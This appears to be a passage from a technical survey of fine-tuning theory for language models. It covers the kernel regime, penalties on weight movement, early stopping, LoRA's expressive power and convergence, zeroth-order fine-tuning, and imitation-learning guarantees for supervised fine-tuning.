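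### Why a few examples can be enough

In the two-weight model, training never moves the second weight, because the training output does not depend on it. More generally, gradient descent in the kernel regime moves the weights only along combinations of the training gradients. After training on $n$ examples, the output on any input is

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$$

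so 32 examples leave only 32 coefficients to determine, however many weights the model has.

Thirty-two coefficients can still fit 32 wrong labels, but overfitting is limited because some patterns take longer to learn than others. Suppose both inputs of the two-weight model are now training examples. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 1.6 for the average of the two outputs and 0.4 for their difference. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 16% of the error in the average and 4% of the error in the difference. After ten steps the model has learned 83% of a label that the examples share, but only 34% of a pair of opposite labels. If the labels differ because one is wrong, stopping at ten steps leaves most of the mistake unlearned, whereas after 100 steps the model has learned 98% of it.

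This helps only if inputs with similar gradients tend to have the same correct label. Malladi and colleagues do not prove this condition. They cite earlier results that bound a network's error on new data using the eigenvalues of its kernel, but leave such a bound for language model fine-tuning to future work.

### Natural tasks and prompts

To show that a pre-trained model can satisfy the two conditions, Malladi and colleagues assume that the task is natural. They call a task natural if the derivative $\chi$ goes to zero on every example as the pre-trained model becomes infinitely wide, which means that an infinitely wide model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning. This definition differs from the earlier one by Saunshi, Malladi and Arora.

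The theorem states that, in the limit of infinite width, fine-tuning on a natural task has both properties of the kernel regime, provided that the model's outputs stay finite as width grows and fine-tuning can still change them. It covers transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. Intuitively, a model that almost solves a task needs only a small adjustment.

Whether a task is natural depends on the prompt. A fill-in-the-blank prompt, like the earlier one for film reviews, turns classification into the kind of prediction the model learned in pre-training. Developers can instead attach a new classifier to the model, but a classifier with random starting weights makes errors no matter how wide the model is, so the premise fails.

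Adam needs a different kernel. Early in training, with a small learning rate, its update is close to the sign of the gradient, which moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$. In the kernel regime the output then changes by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi_t)\,\big\langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0),\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t;\theta_0))\big\rangle$$

The size of the error no longer matters, and the kernel is not symmetric. In the two-weight case, a step on the input with gradient $(1,0)$ moves the other input's output by $0.6\eta$. A step on the other input, whose gradient $(0.6,0.8)$ has signs $(1,1)$, moves the first input's output by $\eta$. The result covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

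### Results on 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that predicts hidden words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class and drew five random training sets for each. They checked whether a classifier built from the kernel did as well as fine-tuning and whether the linear approximation recovered the improvement from fine-tuning. They also measured how much the kernel changed.

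The kernel classifier came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on eight of these fine-tuning also consistently showed kernel behaviour. The prompt made a large difference. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class and plain gradient descent, fine-tuning with a prompt reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. Without a prompt, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and the kernel 62.3%.

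Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on five tasks: TREC (classifying questions by type), MPQA (judging whether a short phrase is positive), and the sentence-pair tasks MNLI, SNLI and QNLI. The table compares some of them with two sentiment tasks, with models fine-tuned using Adam on 64 examples per class. The linearised model is the first-order approximation around the pre-trained model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights.

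| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Linearised model | Fine-tuned model | Share of the gain that the linearised model recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| SST-5 (five levels of sentiment) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
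| SNLI (the same, for image captions) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

On MNLI with plain gradient descent, the kernel scored below fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data, from 6 points with 16 examples per class to 8 points with 64 and 11 points with 512.

Malladi and colleagues attribute the kernel's failures to the prompts. The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question, and the MNLI prompt puts "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. But this explanation does not fit all the results. The pre-trained model does much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel fails. It does close to chance on RTE, another sentence-pair task, where the kernel does about as well as fine-tuning. If being close to a solution produced kernel behaviour, one would expect the opposite. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on these tasks remains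 unexplained.

The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, the kernel classifier did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task within the kernel regime, but a larger rate gave the best accuracy. Developers normally choose the rate for accuracy, so fine-tuning may leave the regime even when a smaller rate would have kept it there.

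### A penalty on distance from the starting weights

Developers can also keep the model near its starting weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) do this by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to a squared loss in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. The KL penalty with weight $\beta$ limits changes in the output probabilities instead.

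Let $E$ be the size of the initial error on the training set, $L$ a bound on how quickly the outputs change with the weights, and $L'$ a bound on how quickly the gradients do. After training for a time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps), the weights have moved by at most

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le 2LE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, the right-hand side is $2LEt$, which grows without limit, but with a penalty it stays below $2LE/\lambda$. By Taylor's theorem, a model whose weights have moved a distance $d$ differs from its linear approximation at the same weights by at most $L'd^2/2$, so doubling $\lambda$ cuts the long-run bound on this difference by a factor of four. The constants $L$ and $L'$ only need to hold within some radius $r$ of the starting weights, and choosing $\lambda \ge 2LE/r$ keeps the model inside that radius.

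Their main theorem compares the fine-tuned model with a linear model trained separately on the same data. The outputs of the two differ by at most

$$2L^2E\left(\frac{4L'E}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the term that contains $L'$, but the 1 remains. In the proof, the linear model trains without the penalty, so the penalty itself makes the two models differ. For example, suppose the model is exactly linear, so $L'=0$, and has one training output that starts at 0 and has a target of 1. With $L=E=\lambda=1$, the penalised model settles at 2/3 and the unpenalised linear model at 1. The difference approaches 1/3, but the bound is 4.1 at $t=3$ and keeps growing. The theorem is therefore uninformative for long training runs, even when the model is exactly linear.

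Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with penalties of different strengths $\lambda$. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the weights and trains a product of two thin matrices added to them. On SST-2, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced the movement of the weights from 2.52 to 0.34 and the difference from the linear model from 2.79 to 2.30, while accuracy barely changed (from 91.6% to 91.2%). At $\lambda=50$ the difference fell to 1.71, but accuracy fell to 89.3%. Weaker penalties increased the difference. At $\lambda=0.5$ it was 3.33, although the weights moved less than a third as far as they did without a penalty. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor guide to how linear the training was.

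Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict the results of fine-tuning from the kernel's eigenvalues. In the kernel regime, penalised training resembles ridge regression. With a ridge penalty of strength $\sigma$, ridge regression leaves a fraction $\sigma/(\sigma+\mu)$ of the initial error in a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$. For a model whose outputs start at zero, the squared training error therefore lies between $\big(\tfrac{\sigma E}{\sigma+\mu_{\max}}\big)^2$ and $\big(\tfrac{\sigma E}{\sigma+\mu_{\min}}\big)^2$. These bounds suggested that a lower condition number, $(\mu_{\max}+\sigma)/(\mu_{\min}+\sigma)$, would predict better performance.

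The condition number was computed from 32 training examples before fine-tuning. With one choice of trainable weights, the four tasks had condition numbers of about 2,320, 451, 39 and 10, and accuracies after fine-tuning of 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%, so tasks with lower condition numbers had higher accuracy. This ordering also held exactly for three tasks on GPT-2 and nearly held for four on OPT-125M. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to train on a given task. On Yelp reviews, two choices had condition numbers of 274 and 4,167, but accuracies of 88.20% and 88.24%.

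The theorem does not explain the correlation between tasks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number mostly reflected the largest one. With the smallest eigenvalue near zero, the upper bound is about $E^2$, the error before any training, and the lower bound falls as the largest eigenvalue rises. These bounds do not imply that a larger largest eigenvalue goes with worse results. They also concern training error, while the accuracies were measured on new data.

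### Why a few epochs suffice

Fine-tuning usually takes two to five epochs, or passes through the data. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, explain this by dividing the model's error into the part of the target it has not yet learned, the noise it has fitted, and the effect of changes in the kernel. Longer training reduces the first but increases the other two, so there is a best time to stop. If the pre-trained model starts close to the target, it has little left to learn and that time comes early.

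Their theorem covers regression with a wide transformer trained by plain gradient descent. With $N$ examples, stopping training at the best time gives an expected squared error of order $N^{-1/2}$ with high probability, so four times as much data halves the bound. The rate improves if the kernel's eigenvalues fall quickly. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is at most proportional to $k^{-2\beta'}$ for some $\beta' > 1/2$, they expect an error of order $N^{-2\beta'/(2\beta'+1)}$.

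Sun and Raskutti estimated $\beta'$ for six tasks on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The estimates for the three classification tasks were 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and 0.51 for RTE, and the model learned the tasks in that order. The estimates also correctly predicted the order for the three regression tasks. However, the predicted rates are nearly the same. Halving the error should take 3.5 times as much data for Amazon reviews and 3.9 times as much for RTE. In the experiment, the model came close to its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples, while its accuracy on RTE improved slowly and stayed lowest, so most of the difference must come from something other than the rate.

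Nobody can compute the best stopping time in practice, so Sun and Raskutti stop when the error on held-out data no longer improves. The theory therefore supports stopping early but does not imply a particular number of epochs. Sun and Raskutti also compare early stopping to ridge regression, setting the strength of the ridge penalty equal to the training time. The relation should be inverse, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues have it, because longer training fits the data more closely and a stronger penalty has the opposite effect.

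The theorem's treatment of pre-training is a more serious difficulty. Sun and Raskutti do not need the natural-task premise, but their proof places the pre-trained weights very close to the random weights from which pre-training began. Pre-training would then also be in the kernel regime and would barely change the kernel. In this theory, a pre-trained model has an advantage because its outputs start near the target, not because it has learned better features. That is hard to reconcile with the kernel account of fine-tuning, which attributes most of fine-tuning's success to useful features from pre-training.

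### When the features change

Measurements give mixed support to the claim in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) that fine-tuning largely stays in the linear regime because the weights move so little. Malladi and colleagues counted features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which is a loose standard because an entry can triple before its relative change reaches 2. With plain gradient descent, the features on TREC still failed this test in all five training sets. On MNLI, SNLI and QNLI the kernel passed, but the linearised model missed most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

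The three-answer example shows how a change in features can reverse a prediction. After two SFT steps on $c$ with a learning rate of 1, the inner product between the gradients for $b$ and $c$ has fallen from 0.27 to −0.15. Answer $a$ has lost much of its probability by then, so raising the probability of $c$ also lowers that of $b$. Over three steps, the probability of $b$ goes from 0.290 to 0.367, 0.364 and 0.271. A frozen kernel predicts that it keeps rising and that the probability of $c$ reaches 1.06, which is impossible. Whether this example is linear depends on the choice of output, because the logits are exactly linear in the weights and all the curvature comes from converting them to probabilities. In a real model, the logits are not linear in the weights either.

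Nobody has measured the constants $L$ and $L'$ for large models. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report smoothness estimates for RoBERTa-base, but these measure how quickly outputs change with the input, while their theorems concern changes in the weights. The theorems also assume squared loss, while language models are normally trained with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy only reaches zero when the correct answer has probability 1, which requires an infinite logit. Without a penalty or early stopping, the weights can therefore keep moving long after the model classifies every training example correctly, and eventually leave any region where the linear approximation is accurate.

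Long responses are a harder test of the linear approximation than classification, where a single word or score decides the answer. If the approximation overestimates the log-probability of each token by 0.01, it overestimates the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model generating text also reads its own earlier tokens, so one unexpected word changes the input for all later ones. Malladi and colleagues, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, and Sun and Raskutti all tested models with at most 1.3 billion weights on classifying texts or rating the similarity of sentences. It remains open how well the kernel regime describes larger models that write long answers.

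## Why a few directions of change can be enough

In the kernel regime, 32 training examples can move a model's weights in only 32 directions. Developers also restrict the directions on purpose, because a model that can change in fewer ways takes less memory to train. One method picks $d$ random directions in the space of all weights and trains only how far the model moves along each:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

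The matrix $P$ holds the random directions and stays fixed, while $z$ holds $d$ trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches a set share, usually 90%, of full fine-tuning's performance. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer reported in 2021 that 200 trainable numbers were enough for a RoBERTa model on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

A small intrinsic dimension may also help to explain why fine-tuned models do well on new inputs. Gan and colleagues describe a bound for models with a short description. If $\ell$ bits are enough to encode the models for $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each, the average true error exceeds the training error by at most

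$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell\log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2mn}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The base model and the random directions do not count towards $\ell$, because they do not depend on the fine-tuning data. At 16 bits each, 200 numbers take 3,200 bits. For one task with 100,000 examples, the gap is then at most 0.11 with 95% probability. MRPC has fewer than 4,000 training examples, for which the same calculation gives a much weaker 0.55.

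### The LoRA update

LoRA, which Hu and co-authors introduced in 2021, restricts each weight matrix separately. It replaces an $m\times n$ matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $B$ is $m\times r$, $A$ is $r\times n$ and $s$ is a fixed scale. For any input, $BA$ outputs a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the update has rank at most $r$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. With $r=8$, the two factors have $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ entries, or 0.39% as many.

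In the three-answer example, suppose the model's last layer computes the logits as $Wh$, where the vector $h$ represents the prompt. The SFT step on $c$ changed the logits by $v = (-0.70, -0.29, 0.99)$. Adding the rank-1 matrix $vh^\top/\|h\|^2$ to $W$ makes exactly this change, and a matrix of the same form works for any other $v$. A second prompt with a different vector may need an unrelated change, and making both changes would then take a rank-2 matrix.

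A low-rank update may be able to express the desired change, but training won't necessarily find that update. Even if it does, theory may not help developers choose their settings.

### What a restricted update can express

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, calculate the rank that turns a frozen network into any given target. In their simplest case, the frozen network multiplies its input by $L$ square matrices in turn and the target multiplies it by a single matrix. Let $E$ be the target minus the frozen product, and let $\sigma_k(E)$ be its $k$-th largest singular value, which measures how strongly $E$ acts in its $k$-th direction. If the frozen matrices and certain intermediate matrices are invertible, rank-$R$ updates in every layer can reduce the error to exactly

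$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

Each layer's update can add at most $R$ to the rank of the change in the product, so $L$ layers can add at most $RL$. If the singular values of $E$ are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, rank-1 updates leave an error of 1/4 with two layers and no error with four.

For fully connected networks with ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative), a sufficient rank is the frozen network's width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth. A frozen network of width 4,096 with 32 layers can imitate any one-layer target at rank 128. For a 32-layer target, the formula gives rank 4,096, which is full rank and so does not restrict the change. Under mild conditions, a transformer can match any other of the same size at a rank of half the embedding size. With an embedding size of 4,096, that rank is 2,048, and the two low-rank factors together have as many entries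 as the full matrix.

The thresholds are this high because the target can be any network. In fine-tuning, the target is usually close to the base model. If the singular values of $E$ also fall quickly, the first formula gives a small error at a small rank. The proof for ReLU networks also sets the biases so high that most layers become linear, which discards much of what pre-training produced. Zeng and Lee leave open whether training would find any of these solutions.

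Prompt tuning and prefix tuning train artificial tokens in front of the input and leave the weights alone. Their limit does not go away with more trainable numbers. An attention layer computes a weighted average $o$ of vectors from the tokens it reads. If a prefix receives a share $\rho$ of the attention, the result becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,o + \rho\,p$$

where $p$ is an average of the prefix's own vectors. The weights inside $o$ keep their proportions, so if the layer attends nine times as much to one word as to another, no prefix can reverse that. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved this in 2023 and concluded that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but may fail on tasks that need new attention patterns. LoRA can change those patterns, because it can alter the matrices that compute the attention weights. The limit is exact only for a single layer, since a prefix also affects the inputs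 of later layers.

### Whether training finds a good update

Training two factors is harder than training one matrix. Suppose a single weight change is $w = ba$, with loss $\tfrac12(ba-1)^2$. The loss is a parabola in $w$, but as a function of $a$ and $b$ it has minima at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and a higher value at the origin between them. The gradient at the origin is zero, so training that starts there never leaves. LoRA therefore starts with $B$ at zero, which preserves the base model's behaviour, but gives $A$ random values.

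With larger matrices, training might also stop at a spurious local minimum, a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, rule this out for a linearised model with $N$ examples, $K$ outputs per example and a convex loss such as cross-entropy. They prove that full fine-tuning has an optimal update whose rank satisfies $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$, provided that an optimum exists. If LoRA's rank satisfies

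$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} > KN$$

then LoRA has no spurious local minima once a tiny random quadratic penalty has changed the loss slightly. In the existence proof, an update of rank $r$ leaves $r(r+1)/2$ numbers to adjust, and the training outputs impose $KN$ conditions. When there are more numbers than conditions, one can reduce the rank without changing any training output. The theorem does not cover the loss without the random penalty, which is the one developers minimise.

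With 32 examples and two outputs, the condition requires rank 11. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000, it requires rank 506 for a single predicted token, so it is practical only for classification with little data. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since it requires rank 3 even in the three-answer example, where rank 1 can produce any change in the logits.

Jang and colleagues trained a linearised RoBERTa-base on six such tasks. All the ranks they tried reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but lower ranks took longer. Because the model was linearised, the experiment tests the theorem under its assumptions and not on an ordinary network.

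Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, do without linearisation. Their premises are that the full fine-tuning loss has a global minimum of rank $r_\star$, no higher than LoRA's rank $r$, and that the loss is well behaved within some distance of it. In particular, the pull towards the minimum must grow at least in proportion to the distance, with a constant $\alpha > 0$, and the curvature in certain low-rank directions must not exceed a finite $\beta$. Now take any point in this region where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at such a point if it converges at all. If $2\alpha > \beta$, the point is a global minimum. Otherwise it is either a global minimum or a spurious solution $X$ that uses all $r$ directions, with

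$$\sigma_r(X) \ge \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r_\star}(X)$$

A spurious solution must also lie some distance from the global minimum. Kim and colleagues say that training that ends at one fails "loudly", because a developer could recognise the solution by its high rank and large size.

How loudly it fails depends on the constants. Kim and colleagues estimated them for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the film reviews:

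| LoRA rank | $\alpha$ | $\beta/\alpha$ | Smallest possible $\sigma_r/\sigma_{r_\star}$ in a spurious solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 8.0 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 18.7 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 320.8 | 0.6% |
| 64 | −0.0445 | premise fails | no guarantee |

At rank 32, a spurious solution could have a last direction too weak to notice. The estimates of $\alpha$ also come from 1,000 random samples, and the true $\alpha$, a minimum over all cases, can be lower than the estimates but not higher.

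The low-rank premise depends on weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the two factors, $B$ and $A$. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of $BA$, which favours low rank. The equivalence is not exact with AdamW. In full fine-tuning on SST-2 with a penalty on the sum of singular values, the highest rank among the adapted matrices was 749 out of 768 at a penalty of zero, 107 at 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 3 at 0.01. The rank of 107 is above typical LoRA ranks, although Kim and colleagues state that a penalty of 0.001 is enough to bring the rank below them.

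They argue that LoRA will probably reach the good solution because it starts at zero, close to small solutions, and because weight decay favours low rank. In their experiment, training from zero found the global minimum, while training from a large random start led to a high-rank solution with poor test accuracy. The argument is not a proof. Their weight-decay lemma bounds the approximate rank of the final update by $b\log(\varepsilon/4)/\log(1-\mu\lambda)$, where $b$ is the batch size, $\mu$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. With $b=16$, $\mu=0.001$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 5.9 million, while LoRA's rank is at most a few hundred.

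### How fast gradient descent converges

Standard convergence proofs assume that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The constant determines how large a step is safe. A loss that depends on a product of factors has no such constant. In the example with loss $\tfrac12(ba-1)^2$, the curvature along $b$ is $a^2$. Gradient descent on $b$ alone is stable for learning rates below 2 when $a=1$, but only below 0.02 when $a=10$.

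Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, assume only that the loss is bounded below and smooth as a function of the full matrix. They analyse gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a learning rate that shrinks as the factors or the gradient grow. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient is of order $1/\log T$. In the worst case they consider, the squared size of the factors grows linearly with the number of steps, so the learning rate falls like $1/t$ and the sum of the learning rates grows only like $\log T$. If the factors stay bounded, the rate improves to the usual $1/T$.

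The slow rate came from a loose estimate. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and Lui, 2026) proves under the same assumptions that the squared size of the factors grows no faster than $\sqrt t$. This reduces the number of steps needed to get the gradient's size below $\varepsilon$ from $\exp(O(\varepsilon^{-2}))$ to $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes 10,000 steps instead of about $10^{43}$. However, a small gradient does not imply a low loss, since the gradient is zero at the origin on every task.

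Proofs for training on small batches usually assume that the gradient estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance. Wang and colleagues show that these assumptions are too weak for LoRA. In their counterexample, both factors equal $x$ and the loss is $x^4/2$. The noise has finite variance but an infinite third moment, so the expected loss is infinite after one step, however small the learning rate. Real fine-tuning has milder noise because a finite dataset has only finitely many batches. The counterexample shows a gap in the usual proof but does not imply that LoRA diverges in practice.

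Two modified algorithms close the gap. LoRA-NSGDM averages past gradients and gives every step the same length. It needs $O(\varepsilon^{-8})$ gradient estimates under the same two assumptions about noise. LoRA-STORM needs $O(\varepsilon^{-6})$, but it computes two estimates per step and also requires the batch gradients to be smooth on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these bounds are on the order of 100 million and one million estimates, and neither bound applies to AdamW.

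Fine-tuning large models may be easier than the worst case. Mu and Klabjan fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, with an ordinary starting size for $A$. The factors grew so slowly that the learning rate from their theory stayed almost constant, so training may behave like the $1/T$ case for any practical number of steps. In a small image classifier, by contrast, the factors were still growing after 1,000 epochs.

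### Learning rates and starting values

Based on a theoretical analysis, LoRA+, by Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), gives $B$ a higher learning rate than $A$. Each output of $A$ sums over $n$ inputs, so an Adam step with learning rate $\eta$ can change it by up to about $\eta n$ if the inputs have size 1. Each output of $B$ sums over only $r$ terms. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, a rate that is safe for $A$ may be much too low for $B$. In their analysis, as the width $n$ goes to infinity, the rate for $A$ should shrink like $1/n$ while the rate for $B$ stays constant.

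*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 post by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a different interpretation. With Adam, the scale $s$, the two learning rates and the starting size of $A$ together determine only two independent quantities: the size of the first updates and the number of steps before $A$ moves far from its starting values. Raising the learning rate for $B$ increases that number of steps. The team could not improve on the usual settings, which use one learning rate for both factors.

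LoRA-One initializes the low-rank factors from the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix. Suppose a linear model needs a correction $\Delta$ of rank $r$, and its inputs $x$ have independent standard Gaussian entries. The negative gradient of half the squared error at the start is $\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \Delta$, so the first gradient gives the whole correction, and its leading singular vectors are ideal starting values. Wang and colleagues report that the convergence proofs cover linear models and, with modified updates, one nonlinear model. In a language model, a layer's inputs are correlated, so $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ distorts the gradient, and the first step only roughly approximates $\Delta$.

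### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. In supervised fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times that for full fine-tuning, and LoRA's best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The scale $s$ was $32/r$, which makes the update an average of $r$ terms, so its expected size after the first step does not depend on $r$.

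Large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines attribute this to LoRA's use of a product of matrices, which fits the difficulties in the convergence proofs. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices at rank 256 (250 million weights) than when applied only to the other large matrices, those in the MLP layers, at rank 128 (240 million).

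In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this after estimating how much information the rewards provide. If each response provides at most one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each provide at most 320,000 bits, and rank-1 LoRA on this model has about 3 million weights. That is enough to store the information, but the experiment was still needed to show that a rank-1 update can express the right change.

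LoRA also uses only about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these experiments. Full fine-tuning performs three large multiplications per weight matrix: one to run the model, one to pass gradients back to earlier layers and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller multiplications.

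LoRA compares less well with full fine-tuning when there is more to learn. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two on programming and mathematics, with about 100,000 prompt-response pairs and with about 20 billion tokens of further pre-training. LoRA at the usual low ranks did substantially worse, and full fine-tuning produced changes of 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA updates. These high ranks are consistent with the rank of 749 that Kim and colleagues found without a penalty. Full fine-tuning does not normally find a low-rank update, even on tasks where one would do equally well.

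LoRA and full fine-tuning can also reach equal scores with different weights. Shuttleworth and co-authors found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds new singular vectors with large singular values that are nearly perpendicular to all those of the pre-trained matrix. They call these vectors intruder dimensions and link them to forgetting.

### Fine-tuning without gradients

Few directions can matter in another sense if the loss curves sharply in only a few of them. MeZO, which Malladi and other co-authors introduced in 2023, relies on this. It shifts all the weights by a small random vector, then by its opposite, and runs the model both times. It then moves the weights along that vector in proportion to the difference in loss, so it needs little more memory than running the model. With a billion weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and one would expect hardly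 any progress. If $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of curvatures, a step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by $\eta\|g\|^2$ on average, but curvature adds back

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H + 2\,g^\top H g\right)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If a billion directions were equally curved, the learning rate would have to be about a billion times smaller than for gradient descent. MeZO's convergence theorem assumes that the effective rank, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ divided by the largest curvature, is small. The slowdown is then roughly proportional to the effective rank. For example, with one direction of curvature 1 and a million of curvature 0.00001, the effective rank is 11. Malladi and co-authors assume that pre-trained models have a low effective rank but do not derive this from pre-training.

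## What imitation of demonstrations guarantees

A low loss on demonstrations is useful only if it leads to good answers. SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies a demonstrator's actions without seeing rewards. Theorems on imitation learning bound how far the trained model can fall short of the demonstrator.

### Errors in long responses

For a response of $H$ tokens, the KL divergence that SFT minimises, from the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ to the model's policy $\pi$, is a sum with one term per token:

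$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<j}\sim\pi^E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^E(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

Every term in the training loss averages over beginnings that the demonstrator wrote, but when the model answers a user, it continues beginnings that it wrote itself. A single odd token can make the text unlike anything in the demonstrations, and a low loss implies little about what the model writes after that.

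In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound in this way and gave a bound on the shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task gives one point per step, and a learner has a 0.0001 chance of a mistake at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. On average it loses about 0.5 of 100 points on a 100-step task, but 48 of 1,000 points on a 1,000-step task. If the whole response earns a single score between 0 and 1, as is usual for language models, the same kind of bound grows in proportion to length. At the same error rate, the bound is 0.1 for 1,000 tokens, but for 10,000 tokens it reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, and so guarantees nothing.

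Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derived a bound without this dependence for the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Suppose that the demonstrator always gives the same response to a given prompt, that the score of a response lies between 0 and $R$, and that the policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in the class with the lowest loss on $n$ demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

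$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The proof considers whole responses. Suppose the demonstrator writes a response while the model proposes a token at each position, and let $\Delta$ be the probability that they disagree at least once. Until they first disagree, the text is the same whichever one writes it, so $\Delta$ stays the same if they swap roles. This step removes the problem of unfamiliar beginnings. The scores can differ only when the two disagree, so the shortfall is at most $R\Delta$. Maximum likelihood also estimates the distribution of whole responses. By a standard result, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between this estimate and the demonstrator's distribution is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Since $\Delta$ is at most four times this squared distance, the theorem follows.

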